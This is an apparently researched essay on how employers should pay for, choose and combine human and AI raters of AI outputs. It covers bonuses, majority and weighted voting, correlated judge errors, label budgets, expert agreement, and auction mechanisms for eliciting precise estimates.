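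About a third of the questions still had to be repaired at least once before final acceptance. We can't tell from that figure alone whether reviewers would have done worse on flat pay.

### Does more money produce better work?

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them. However, paying people for meeting a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment per piece.

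Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses in four tasks on the same website. Workers received a base payment of 50 cents, plus a $1 bonus if they reached a given standard.

| Task | Participants | Standard for the bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos | 1,000 | 75% of the typos others found | 1.3 more typos found |
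| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 invited | 80% right | Significantly more right answers |
| Copying handwriting | 220 | 90% of words right | No significant difference |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No significant difference |

On the typo task, giving everyone an extra $1 regardless of quality also led people to find 1.3 more typos, but it cost $1.50 a person, compared with 97 cents for the quality bonus. In the simple model, an unconditional payment shouldn't affect effort. Ho and colleagues suggest that people feared the employer would reject poor work, so higher pay gave them more to lose. When the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one typo, people who had no chance of a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos.

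A bonus of 5 cents did little, but people found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar. Requiring them to find 25% or 75% of the typos others had found worked about equally well, though the result for 25% was only marginally significant. Requiring them to find all of those typos did not significantly improve results, perhaps because some people gave up.

Ho and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to whether extra effort improves the result. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but time was not significantly related to quality in copying handwriting or transcribing speech. People already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They transcribed only 75% of the spoken words correctly, which suggests that their ability limited them.

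Rating AI outputs probably includes both kinds of task. A bonus may persuade a programmer to run the code, but it can't help a rater who doesn't know the relevant law. Ho and colleagues recommend telling the two apart by running a small pilot on flat pay and checking whether people who spend longer do better. The comparison is imperfect because skilled raters may also work faster. But if extra time makes no difference, the employer may do better to spend the bonus money on hiring people with more skill.

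## Effort aside, when does one expert beat a crowd?

When a bonus can't make raters more accurate, the employer has to improve accuracy by choosing the right raters. Suppose for now that each rater's accuracy is fixed, whatever the pay, and that one answer in each pair really is better. The employer can then pay for one expert verdict per item or several cheaper ones.

### Counting votes

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how accurate a majority is. If n raters (an odd number) are each right with probability p and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

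Σ (n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2.

If p is above 1/2, this probability rises towards 1 as n grows. If p is below 1/2, it falls towards 0.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Raters needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | About 40 |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 90% (just under) | 94% | 98% | 5 |

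It takes a majority vote of nine raters who are each right 70% of the time to match one expert who is right 90% of the time, so the expert is worth up to nine times a rater's price per verdict. The specialists in the earlier price comparison cost six times the median rate. If everyone spends the same time on each item, the price of one specialist buys six of the 70% raters, whose majority is right 84% of the time when a coin flip settles ties. The expert is therefore the better buy at 90% accuracy but not at 82%, and an employer may find it hard to tell the two apart.

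### Weighing votes

An employer that has verdicts from both an expert and a crowd can combine them, but equal votes give no extra weight to the expert's greater accuracy. A majority vote of one expert who is right 90% of the time and two raters who are each right 70% of the time is right only 87% of the time, less often than the expert alone.

The best rule gives each rater the weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

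and chooses the answer with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published it in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. The weights follow from Bayes' rule. A verdict from a rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while a verdict from a rater at 70% multiplies them by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

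The expert's weight is 2.20 and each 70% rater's is 0.85. Two such raters have a combined weight of 1.69, so their votes never change the decision and the employer may as well not pay for them. Three have a combined weight of 2.54 and can overrule the expert if they all agree, in which case they have a 59% chance of being right (odds of 12.7 to 9).

The best rater should therefore decide alone whenever that rater's weight exceeds the sum of all the others'. Even when it doesn't, the others may add little. If the expert is right 90% of the time, adding three raters who are each right 70% of the time raises the combined accuracy to 91%, and adding five raises it to 92.5%.

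Small differences in skill can change which decision rule is best. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best of them should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority vote, which is right 72% of the time.

Many employers will use a simple majority anyway, because it doesn't require them to know anyone's exact accuracy. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, prove that adding two raters to an odd-sized group makes its majority more accurate if their combined weight exceeds that of the group's best member. Adding two raters who are 60% and 65% accurate therefore improves the majority of any odd-sized group whose members are all 70% accurate, even though it lowers the group's average accuracy.

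### When raters make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the raters always go wrong together. If one vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The n votes then carry as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. That number stays below 1/ρ however many raters the employer adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

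*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten AI judges on choosing the better of two answers. The judges were five open models, each run with two sets of instructions. The correlation between their mistakes averaged 0.206, so the variance of their average vote was 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85 times what it would have been for independent judges. The ten votes were therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones.

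Hossain and colleagues warn that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be, because the pattern of shared mistakes matters too. In each row of the next table, every rater is right 70% of the time overall.

| How mistakes arise | Correlation | Majority of 9 | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| On a fifth of items, all raters copy one source that is right 70% of the time | 0.20 | 86% | 94% |
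| On a fifth of items, a trap leaves each rater only a 30% chance of being right (80% on the rest) | 0.19 | 80% | 80% |

With copying, matching the expert takes about 15 raters instead of nine. If raters copy on more than a third of the items, no number of them is enough. With traps, the crowd never gets past 80%, because a larger crowd is only more likely to choose the wrong answer on the trap items. A polished legal brief with a false citation may be such an item for people who don't check citations.

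If the employer knows which raters share mistakes, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating those raters as a bloc. Suppose three of five raters copy the same chatbot's answers, the other two work independently, and each of the five is right 70% of the time. The copiers always form a majority, so the group is also right 70% of the time. Counting their three votes as one raises that to 78%.

Using different chatbots may not help much. Hossain and colleagues also tested three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of answer pairs, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models gave more independent information but made the majority vote slightly less accurate.

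People seem to share fewer mistakes than AI models do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how one sentence relates to another, using items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison favours people because Kohli took the majority of the same 100 labels as the right answer, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct.

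The best single model matched or beat the panel's majority vote on every dataset, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But Kohli needed the answer key to identify that model.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The weights require each rater's accuracy. Test items can provide it, but the employer can also infer it from how often raters agree. Suppose an expert at 90% and two raters at 70% make unrelated mistakes. The expert matches each of the others on 66% of items, while the other two match each other on 58%. If m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃ are the three match rates, rater 1's accuracy p satisfies

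(2p − 1)² = (2m₁₂ − 1)(2m₁₃ − 1) / (2m₂₃ − 1).

Here the right side is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so p is 90%. The employer doesn't need an answer key, as long as they can assume that raters are right more often than not.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version in 1979. It works for any number of raters and answers, and can record different error rates for different kinds of item. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos that people rated for viewers' engagement, used it in these steps:

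1. Estimate the right answer to each item from the raters' verdicts.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, such as a fixed number of rounds.

The method works well when it has plenty of data and a few good raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five experts, five mediocre raters and two raters who were usually wrong. With three to seven verdicts on each of 1,500 items, the method recovered the right answers six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Without the two bad raters, the advantage was about half as large.

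But each simulated rater judged several hundred items on average. If the three raters in the earlier example share only 20 items, the two weaker ones will agree on half or fewer about 30% of the time. The denominator is then zero or negative, so the formula gives no usable answer.

A short set of test items causes a similar problem. A rater at 70% has a 17% chance of getting five test items in a row right. The estimated accuracy is then 100%, so the weight is infinite and this rater overrules everyone. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half. But this rule gives an excellent rater too little weight. Even with accurate estimates, three raters at 70% can outvote one at 99%, whereas the best rule would require six. A compromise is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each rater's record, so that five out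 of five counts as 86%.

More data doesn't fix a wrong model of the raters. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which some raters are expert in only one type of item. Dawid and Skene's method gives those raters most of the weight and then gets the other type wrong, while a majority vote works well. The method also fails when raters share mistakes, because it judges skill by agreement, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes as "a popularity contest for labels". Raters who all pick the longer answer would look like experts. On one of Kohli's datasets, the method was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for a simple majority.

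### More labels per item, or more items?

So far the aim has been to get each verdict right. An employer that wants to know which of two AI models is better doesn't need that, because mistakes on individual items can cancel out across the whole test. It can buy one verdict on each of 900 items or three on each of 300.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study this choice for classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, such as a reward model choosing between two answers. They prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier. A numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings gave the same result for smaller budgets.

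Suppose each label is right with probability q. The better classifier's measured lead will on average be its true lead multiplied by 2q − 1. If q is 70%, this factor is 0.4. A majority of three labels is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.568, or 1.42 times as much. But with the same total number of labels, the test then has a third as many items, so chance fluctuations in the result grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which outweighs the gain.

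For two classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 75% and unrelated mistakes, the results are roughly:

| Use of 900 labels at 70% accuracy | Chance of picking the better classifier |
|---|---|
| 900 items, one label each | 84% |
| 300 items, three labels each | 80% |
| 100 items, nine labels each | 75% |

By the same arithmetic, an expert is worth less in a test that compares classifiers. Four labels that are each 70% accurate, on four different items, give the employer about as much information as one label that is 90% accurate, although matching the expert on a single item takes nine of the weaker labels. If extra items cost nothing, an expert who charges six times as much per label would therefore be a poor buy for such a test.

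Dorner and Hardt list exceptions to collecting one label per item. Several labels may be better if new items are expensive or if the employer needs a classifier's exact accuracy. One label per item can also fail if label errors favour the worse classifier. For example, if raters prefer long answers and the worse reward model also scores them higher, more items only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Dorner and Hardt also recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample to find out where the instructions are unclear.

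*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) makes a different recommendation. It accounts for differences among raters and finds that collecting more responses per item can be an efficient way to get a statistically significant result, particularly with measures that compare the whole spread of responses. The two papers address different questions. Dorner and Hardt treat the majority's verdict as the truth, and a single label per item is enough to learn about that on average, though it can't show how divided people are on an item.

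Either way, employers often buy too few judgements. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many comparisons of generative models, even well-sampled ones, would need far more judgements to detect a difference reliably. For example, if people prefer one model's answers 52% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 4,900 independent judgements.

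### How much do experts agree about AI outputs?

So far we have assumed that the expert is right 90% of the time. Studies of AI outputs rarely have an answer key to test this, but they report how often experts agree.

| Work | What experts judged | Pairs of experts who agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks, *MKA* | Whether work met a specific criterion | 99.8% | 58% |
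| Medical answers, HealthBench | Whether an answer met a criterion | 78% | 65% |
| Professional tasks, *GDPval* | Which piece of work was better | 71% | About 50% |

In *GDPval* (2025), people from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes, each expert would be right 82% of the time and a majority of three 92% of the time, so extra experts would be worth having. To the extent that the disagreements reflect taste, individual experts are more accurate than 82%, and extra ones mainly show how opinion is divided.

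The three experts in *MKA* (2026) instead inspected the task's files and marked each criterion in a rubric as pass or fail. They all agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. When experts agree that often, a second verdict is useful for little except checking that the first expert did the work. It may be cheaper to write precise criteria once than to pay three people to debate every item.

A rubric alone doesn't guarantee agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI-written health answers met given criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They agreed on clearly good or bad answers but not on borderline ones. Most of the criteria called for value judgements, which may partly explain the contrast with *MKA*.

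Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. That figure reflects how much physicians differ in strictness, so they could still differ in accuracy. But dropping the harshest and most lenient ones would achieve little. When a case lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The employer can supply missing information without hiring anyone, though its absence explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

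Agreement can also vary within one job. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI-written emotional support. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. Comparable figures for programmers who rate AI-written code seem to be scarce.

Lay raters agreed less in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which had 468 people on Prolific judge 900 answers by AI assistants, with about five people per answer. On a similar scale, agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32. The researchers looked at cases where the raters disagreed with an AI judge and tended to side with the AI. They suggest that the raters may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time, so the low figure may reflect effort as well as skill.

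Averaging over more lay raters would reduce random differences like these, but not a bias they share. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how lay raters and trained experts rated empathy in supportive communication. Median agreement between the two groups was 0.33, and the lay raters gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 aspects. If the experts are right, this is the trap pattern from the earlier table, and a larger crowd would give the same inflated scores with less random variation.

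### Do expert labels produce better models?

AI companies buy expert verdicts mainly in the hope of better models, but there is little public evidence on whether expert verdicts produce them. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same model once on expert verdicts and once on ordinary verdicts bought for the same money.

Older studies compared quantity with quality in simpler settings. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study in which several labels per item worked better for a simple learning method when labels were very noisy, and a 2021 study that found the opposite for language models fine-tuned on labels with realistic noise. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old items became more valuable relative to labelling new ones as the errors increased. *Balancing Label Quantity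 and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* cites evidence that large pretrained models often tend to give correct answers even when trained on poor labels, which weakens the case for expensive labels.

That last finding probably depends on the kind of error. A model trained on many items can average out random slips, much as a comparison of classifiers does. But if most ordinary raters prefer a confident wrong answer, the model will learn that preference because it is a regular pattern in the data. Expert labels are therefore likely to be worth more when ordinary raters make the same mistakes than when they are merely inconsistent.

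## If answers can be checked later, should only the most capable rater be hired?

A rater who spends longer on an item usually judges it better, so an employer that wants more accuracy can pay its best rater to take more care or spread the work over several raters. Luo, Shah and colleagues (2018) show in *Parametric Prediction from Parametric Agents* that the employer should hire only the most capable rater if each extra bit of care adds the same burden for a rater, but several raters if each bit adds more than the last.

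### An auction for precise estimates

In the model, the employer wants to predict a number that later becomes known. Suppose the employer asks raters how many minutes an editor will need to correct an AI-written report, and the editor then corrects it and records the time.

A rater's estimates scatter around the truth, and the rater's **precision** is one divided by the variance of the errors. If a standard deviation of 10 minutes counts as one unit of precision, four units mean a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and 16 units mean 2.5. When raters' errors are unrelated and the employer weights each estimate by its precision, as with weighted votes, the combined estimate's precision is the sum of the raters' precisions.

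Producing precision q costs a rater C(q, θ), where θ is a number only the rater knows. A low θ means an able rater. The mechanism, which Luo and colleagues call COPE (for "cost and prediction elicitation"), has four steps:

1. Each rater states a θ, which serves as a bid.
2. The employer uses the bids to decide how much precision to buy from each rater, and sets their payment rules.
3. The raters do the work and report their estimates.
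4. When the truth comes out, each rater receives a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error.

The penalty works like the quadratic scoring rule. Raters do best to report their honest estimate, and a larger penalty makes them work harder.

### When extra care always costs the same

Suppose q units of work cost a rater θq, and three raters have a θ of $1, $2 and $4. Moving a unit of work to the $1 rater saves $1 if it comes from the $2 rater and $3 if it comes from the $4 rater, and the combined estimate stays just as accurate. The employer should therefore buy all the work from the $1 rater.

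How much precision the employer should buy depends on what errors cost. If the employer loses 16 cents per squared minute of error, then with total precision Q it loses 16/Q dollars on average. Effort costs Q dollars, so the total cost is 16/Q + Q. This is lowest at Q = 4, where errors and effort cost $4 each.

To get four units from this rater, the employer sets a penalty of B dollars per 100 squared minutes. The rater chooses q to maximize −B/q − θq, so B must be θq² = $16, or 16 cents per squared minute. This penalty equals the employer's loss, so the rater takes as much care as the employer wants.

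"Most capable" here means cheapest per unit of precision, not necessarily most expert. A specialist who charges $300 an hour must be more than six times as fast as a generalist who charges $50 to have the lower θ. If the specialist is only three times as fast, then under the theorem the employer should hire the generalist and pay for more hours.

### What hidden skill adds to the price

If the employer doesn't know the raters' costs, an able rater can claim to be less able and ask for more money. To get honest bids, the employer has to pay able raters at least what they could gain by overstating their costs.

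Suppose the raters in a large pool have costs spread evenly from $1 a unit upwards, and the employer asks those whose costs are between $2.00 and $2.01 to do one more unit each. Each extra unit takes about $2 of effort. But a rater whose cost is just under $2.00 could now claim a cost of $2.01, do the extra unit and gain a cent, so the employer has to pay that rater a cent more to report honestly. The next cheaper rater could then gain by imitating that one, and so on, so every rater down to $1 has to be paid the extra cent. There are 100 times as many raters between $1 and $2 as between $2.00 and $2.01, so each extra unit adds $1 of rent to the $2 of effort and costs the employer about $3 in total.

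This figure is the **adjusted cost** (economists call it the virtual cost). In general it is

θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of raters who cost less than θ and f(θ) is the density of raters at θ. When costs are spread evenly, F/f equals θ − θ_min, so the adjusted cost is 2θ − θ_min. The three raters in the example have adjusted costs of $1, $3 and $7. The most able possible rater's cost isn't adjusted, because nobody cheaper could imitate them.

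With constant costs, the adjustment doesn't change who gets the job, as long as adjusted cost rises with θ, but it does change how much work the employer buys. If the best available rater costs $2, the employer buys 2.3 units instead of the 2.8 it would buy if it knew the cost. Wang's menu of contracts for lawyers cut the slow lawyer's workload for the same reason.

The rent depends on how close the competition is. A winner whose cost is $1 earns $2.93 beyond the cost of effort if the next-lowest bid is $2, but only 38 cents if it is $1.10. Hiring a single rater can therefore be cheap when two or three able people compete for the job, but becomes expensive when one expert is far ahead of the rest.

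### When extra care costs more and more

If the cost is instead θq²/2, the next unit costs θq, which is almost nothing when a rater starts and rises as they do more. Giving all the work to one rater therefore means using that person's expensive later units when other raters could supply their first units at low cost.

The employer saves money by moving work between raters until the next unit has the same adjusted cost for all of them, which happens when (2θ − θ_min) × q is equal across raters. Each rater's share of the work is therefore inversely proportional to their 2θ − θ_min.

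| Rater's θ | Adjusted cost | Share if θ is known | Share if θ is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57% | 68% |
| 2 | 3 | 29% | 23% |
| 4 | 7 | 14% | 10% |

When skill is hidden, more of the work goes to the best rater, because each unit a weak rater produces also raises the rent paid to anyone who could pass for that rater. With the same cost of errors as before, the best rater produces 1.94 units instead of 1.74, and the total falls from 3.04 to 2.87.

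An employer that misjudges how costs rise can lose a lot. The next table shows the combined cost of errors and effort for an employer that knows the three raters' skills and buys the best total amount of effort under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Extra care costs the same | Extra care costs more and more |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best rater | $8.00 | $9.52 |
| Equal shares for all three | $12.22 | $8.76 |
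| Best division of the work | $8.00 | $7.90 |

When costs rise, three raters sharing the work equally cost less in total than the best rater alone, even though one of them is four times as expensive. But sharing the work equally when costs are constant raises the total by 53%, more than the 21% added by relying on the best rater when costs rise.

An earlier version, *Parametric Prediction from Parametric Agents* (2016), uses simulations to compare the mechanism with schemes that treat all raters as equally able. The mechanism raised the employer's profit by at least 10% when marginal costs were constant and at least 5% when they rose. The abstract reports a gain of more than 30%, but the lower figures are the safer guide. The comparison also favors the mechanism, because any employer that keeps records would notice some differences in skill, and the simulated raters behave as the theory assumes.

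### Large fines and late answers

The squared-error penalty has no upper limit, so payments can fall below zero. In the example, the $1 rater with a $2 rival receives $10.93 minus 16 cents per squared minute of error. The rater earns $6.93 for an estimate that is 5 minutes off but owes $5.07 for one that is 10 minutes off. If errors follow a bell curve, even a careful rater will owe money on about one estimate in ten.

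Settling pay after a batch of estimates solves most of this problem. Over 100 estimates, a careful rater earns $693 on average, with a standard deviation of about $57, so a rule that total pay can't go below zero would almost never affect them. A rater who guessed wildly would earn nothing.

A more basic requirement is that the employer eventually learns the true answer, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. This happens with editing time or the number of bugs that users later report in a program, but never with the question of which of two poems is better. If the employer learns the true answer for only a random tenth of the items, the possible fines on those items grow tenfold.

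### An auction that needs no estimate of costs

To calculate adjusted costs, the employer has to know how θ is distributed among raters. Braverman and Oshri (2018) avoid this requirement in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, and they don't assume that costs follow any particular curve.

In one model, an employer wants an expert's probability for some event. It offers a contract that pays the expert the forecast's full value to the employer, and experts bid for the contract. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner receives the forecast's full value and bears the full cost of the research, they do as much research as the employer would order if it could watch them.

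Suppose the best expert's research would be worth $10 more than it costs, and the second-best expert's would be worth $7 more than it costs. The best expert wins, pays $7 and keeps $3. The employer gains as much as if it employed the second-best expert and could fully supervise them. Each expert's best strategy is to bid honestly, whatever the others bid.

If the same auction were used for the editing estimates, errors and pay together would cost the employer $11.31 an item, compared with $10.93 under the mechanism of Luo and colleagues, which requires knowing the distribution of costs. An employer might gladly accept the extra 38 cents to avoid having to estimate that distribution.

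The fee makes the no-fines condition harder to satisfy. Braverman and Oshri compare two contracts that both pay an expert 100 on average when an event has a 90% chance of happening. If the event doesn't happen, the expert loses 8,000 under one contract and 8,000,000 under the other. They suggest allowing only reports whose worst outcome the expert can afford, but this limits the research that is worth doing and so lowers the bids.

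Braverman and Oshri's auction can hire only the best expert, so it gives no independent support for hiring only the best. They say that combining experts is difficult because the value of one expert's research may depend on what the others can find out. They expect progress to be easier when the experts' information is independent, which the model with several raters assumes.

### Can a longer look replace a second person?

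With constant costs, one rater who works twice as long is as good as two raters. Economists have a general theory of such costs. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start from three principles:

- More informative evidence costs more.
- Two independent pieces of evidence cost the sum of their separate costs.
- A method that yields evidence only half the time costs half as much.

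They propose this as a natural starting point, just as economists often start with a constant cost per unit for ordinary goods. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that a constant price per unit of precision makes sense when information has a market price or a physical cost of production. For example, a laboratory may charge by the blood test, and a second test on a new sample provides as much new evidence as the first.

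When a rater rereads the same report, however, part of the error can be lasting, meaning that more effort doesn't remove it. For example, someone who doesn't know that the client requires a particular citation style will miss citations in the wrong style on the tenth reading as well as on the first.

Luo and colleagues leave out lasting errors, but a short extension of their model shows how much they matter. Let each rater's estimate contain a lasting error with variance β, unrelated to other raters' lasting errors, as well as the ordinary error that shrinks with effort. If n equally able raters share Q units of effort equally, the variance of their average is

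β/n + 1/Q.

More total effort reduces only the second term. Reducing the first requires more people. The table shows the standard deviation of the combined error for different ways of dividing four units of effort. The total cost of effort is the same in every row.

| Division of the work | No lasting error | Lasting error of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, four units | 5.0 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
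| Two raters, two units each | 5.0 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Four raters, one unit each | 5.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

Several raters can therefore be worth hiring even when each rater's cost per unit of effort is constant and the raters differ in skill. With a lasting error, a rater who puts in q units of effort supplies only q/(1 + βq) units of precision, so the next unit of precision costs θ(1 + βq)². In the example, β is 0.25 and the $1 rater working alone puts in four units of effort, so one more unit of precision would cost $4. Precision from the $2 rater starts at $2 per unit, or $3 after the adjustment for hidden skill, so that rater is now worth hiring too.

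If the employer knows the raters' skills, the best division of effort is 77% for the $1 rater, 23% for the $2 rater and still none for the $4 rater. Adding the second rater lowers the combined cost of errors and effort from $12.00 to $11.31 an item.

Lasting errors also limit the advice to hire a cheap generalist for more hours. A generalist whose lasting error has a standard deviation of 10 minutes cannot supply more than one unit of precision, however long they work.

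Some lasting errors are easy to correct once the true answers are known. If a rater always guesses 5 minutes too low, the employer will see this in their record and add 5 minutes. After 100 estimates whose other errors have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the employer knows the rater's average error to within about half a minute. The reason to hire a second person is therefore to catch errors that vary from item to item but that the first person would repeat on a second reading, such as overlooking a clause in one contract and misunderstanding a formula in the next report.

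### Limited hours and the cost of hiring

The best rater can work only so many hours, so an employer with thousands of reports a week will need other people. It may still need only one person for each report. If costs are constant and there are no lasting errors, it should give the best rater as many reports as they can handle and let the next-best rater estimate the rest alone.

The best rater should also spend less time on each report. If the $1 rater's hours run out and the $2 rater takes over the remaining reports, an extra unit from the $1 rater is worth $2, because it saves buying one from the $2 rater. The employer should then ask for 2.8 units per report instead of four, which lets the best rater handle 41% more reports.

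Hiring costs favor hiring only the best rater. Suppose interviewing and training a second rater costs $500. In the example with lasting errors, that rater saves 69 cents an item, so the employer recovers this cost after about 730 items. A company with a year of similar work should hire the second rater, but a company with a single test of 300 items should rely on the best rater alone.

If raters are equally able and recruiting each one adds h dollars per item, the best number to hire is √(vβ/h), where v is the cost of one unit of squared error. In the example, vβ is $4, so the employer should hire two raters if h is $1 and four if h is 25 cents. Halving h raises the best number by only about 40%.

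### Which cost curve fits rating work?

Hiring one rater can be better than hiring a crowd even when the cost of accuracy rises steeply, as it does in the two-answer model, where the cost is 10e². For 90 cents, the employer can get either one rater who is 80% accurate or nine equally able raters who are each 60% accurate, at 10 cents each. The majority of the nine is right only 73% of the time, because a verdict that is barely better than a guess contains very little information.

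Three raters are together as accurate as one rater who is right 80% of the time if each of the three is right about 71% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Hiring three is therefore cheaper only if reaching 71% takes less than a third of the effort of reaching 80%. With the curve 10e², it takes half, so hiring one rater is cheaper.

Extra effort by one rater probably becomes less productive sooner on some parts of a rating job than on others. Each citation takes about the same effort to look up until the rater gets tired, so one efficient person can do them all. Spotting flaws in an argument may be quick at first and then slow, since a reader tends to find the obvious flaws in the first few minutes. A second reader who notices different things may then find more than the first would in another hour.

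The evidence described so far is only suggestive. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people who spent longer found more typos but didn't transcribe speech any better. The experts in *GDPval* averaged more than an hour per comparison and still disagreed 29% of the time. Their disagreement suggests that raters who take a long time still make errors that a second person might not, though it could also reflect differences in taste.

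An employer can test this on its own work with a small experiment. It randomly assigns some items whose answers it will later learn to one rater for an hour, and others to two similar raters for half an hour each. If the single rater does as well as the average of the two, extra time is a good substitute for extra people. If the pair does better, the employer can look for the reason by also testing one rater at half an hour and at two hours. If errors stop shrinking after the first hour, that suggests the rater lacks knowledge or makes mistakes that more time doesn't fix. If raters also demand a higher rate for the second hour, rising costs are part of the explanation.

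### Learning about several raters at once

The auctions assume that raters know their own costs and can state them. *Online Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2023) studies an employer that hires several people and must learn from experience how costly and informative their work is. Each rater chooses among a few levels of effort, and the correct answer becomes known after every round.

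The paper gives no general rule for how many raters to use. If the employer knows each rater's costs and accuracy, it can efficiently compute the best plan, which may give one rater all the work or divide it among several.

Their results do show that comparing raters when setting their pay can save money if they share mistakes, even though the truth is known. When mistakes are unrelated, the employer loses nothing by paying each rater only according to their own report and the truth.

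In the paper's example, effort raises the first rater's accuracy from a half to two-thirds. If that effort costs $1, paying this rater separately takes a bonus of $6 for a right answer, or $4 on average. A second rater can look at no cost, and when both look, they always reach the same opinion. The employer secretly has the second rater look at a tenth of the items. It pays the first rater $24 for each of those items that both get right and nothing otherwise, so average pay falls to $1.60. Guessing earns much less than before, because an idle first rater would be right half the time but right together with the second rater only a quarter of the time. The saving depends on a second rater who works for nothing and makes exactly the same mistakes, which few employers will find.

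When the employer doesn't know the raters, Cacciamani and colleagues' algorithm first pays for each combination of effort levels many times to learn how accurate the reports are. It then measures the cost of effort by mixing two payment rules, one that makes a rater work hard and one that doesn't, and adjusting the mixture until the rater switches, which happens when the extra pay from working hard equals its extra cost. Over T rounds, the employer's regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best earlier result for a single rater.

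The number of raters still matters, because the algorithm has to try every combination of their effort levels. With three levels each, two raters have nine combinations and five raters have 243. In a run of a million rounds, the algorithm tries each combination at least 10,000 times, which takes 9% of the rounds with two raters. With five, it would take more than 2.4 million rounds, so the run would end before every combination had been tried often enough.

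It also assumes that the employer can see which level of effort each rater chose and already knows a payment rule that would induce each level. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025), which studies a single agent, suggests ways to observe the choice when the work is a survey. The employer can host the questionnaire on its own website or require that some of the investigators be its trusted employees, but neither method would reveal how carefully someone read a legal brief.

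## If answers cannot be checked, how many raters are needed, and how good must they be?

Nobody can check which of two poems is better, and checking which of two legal briefs is better may cost more than the answer is worth. For such items, the employer can base pay only on what the raters report.

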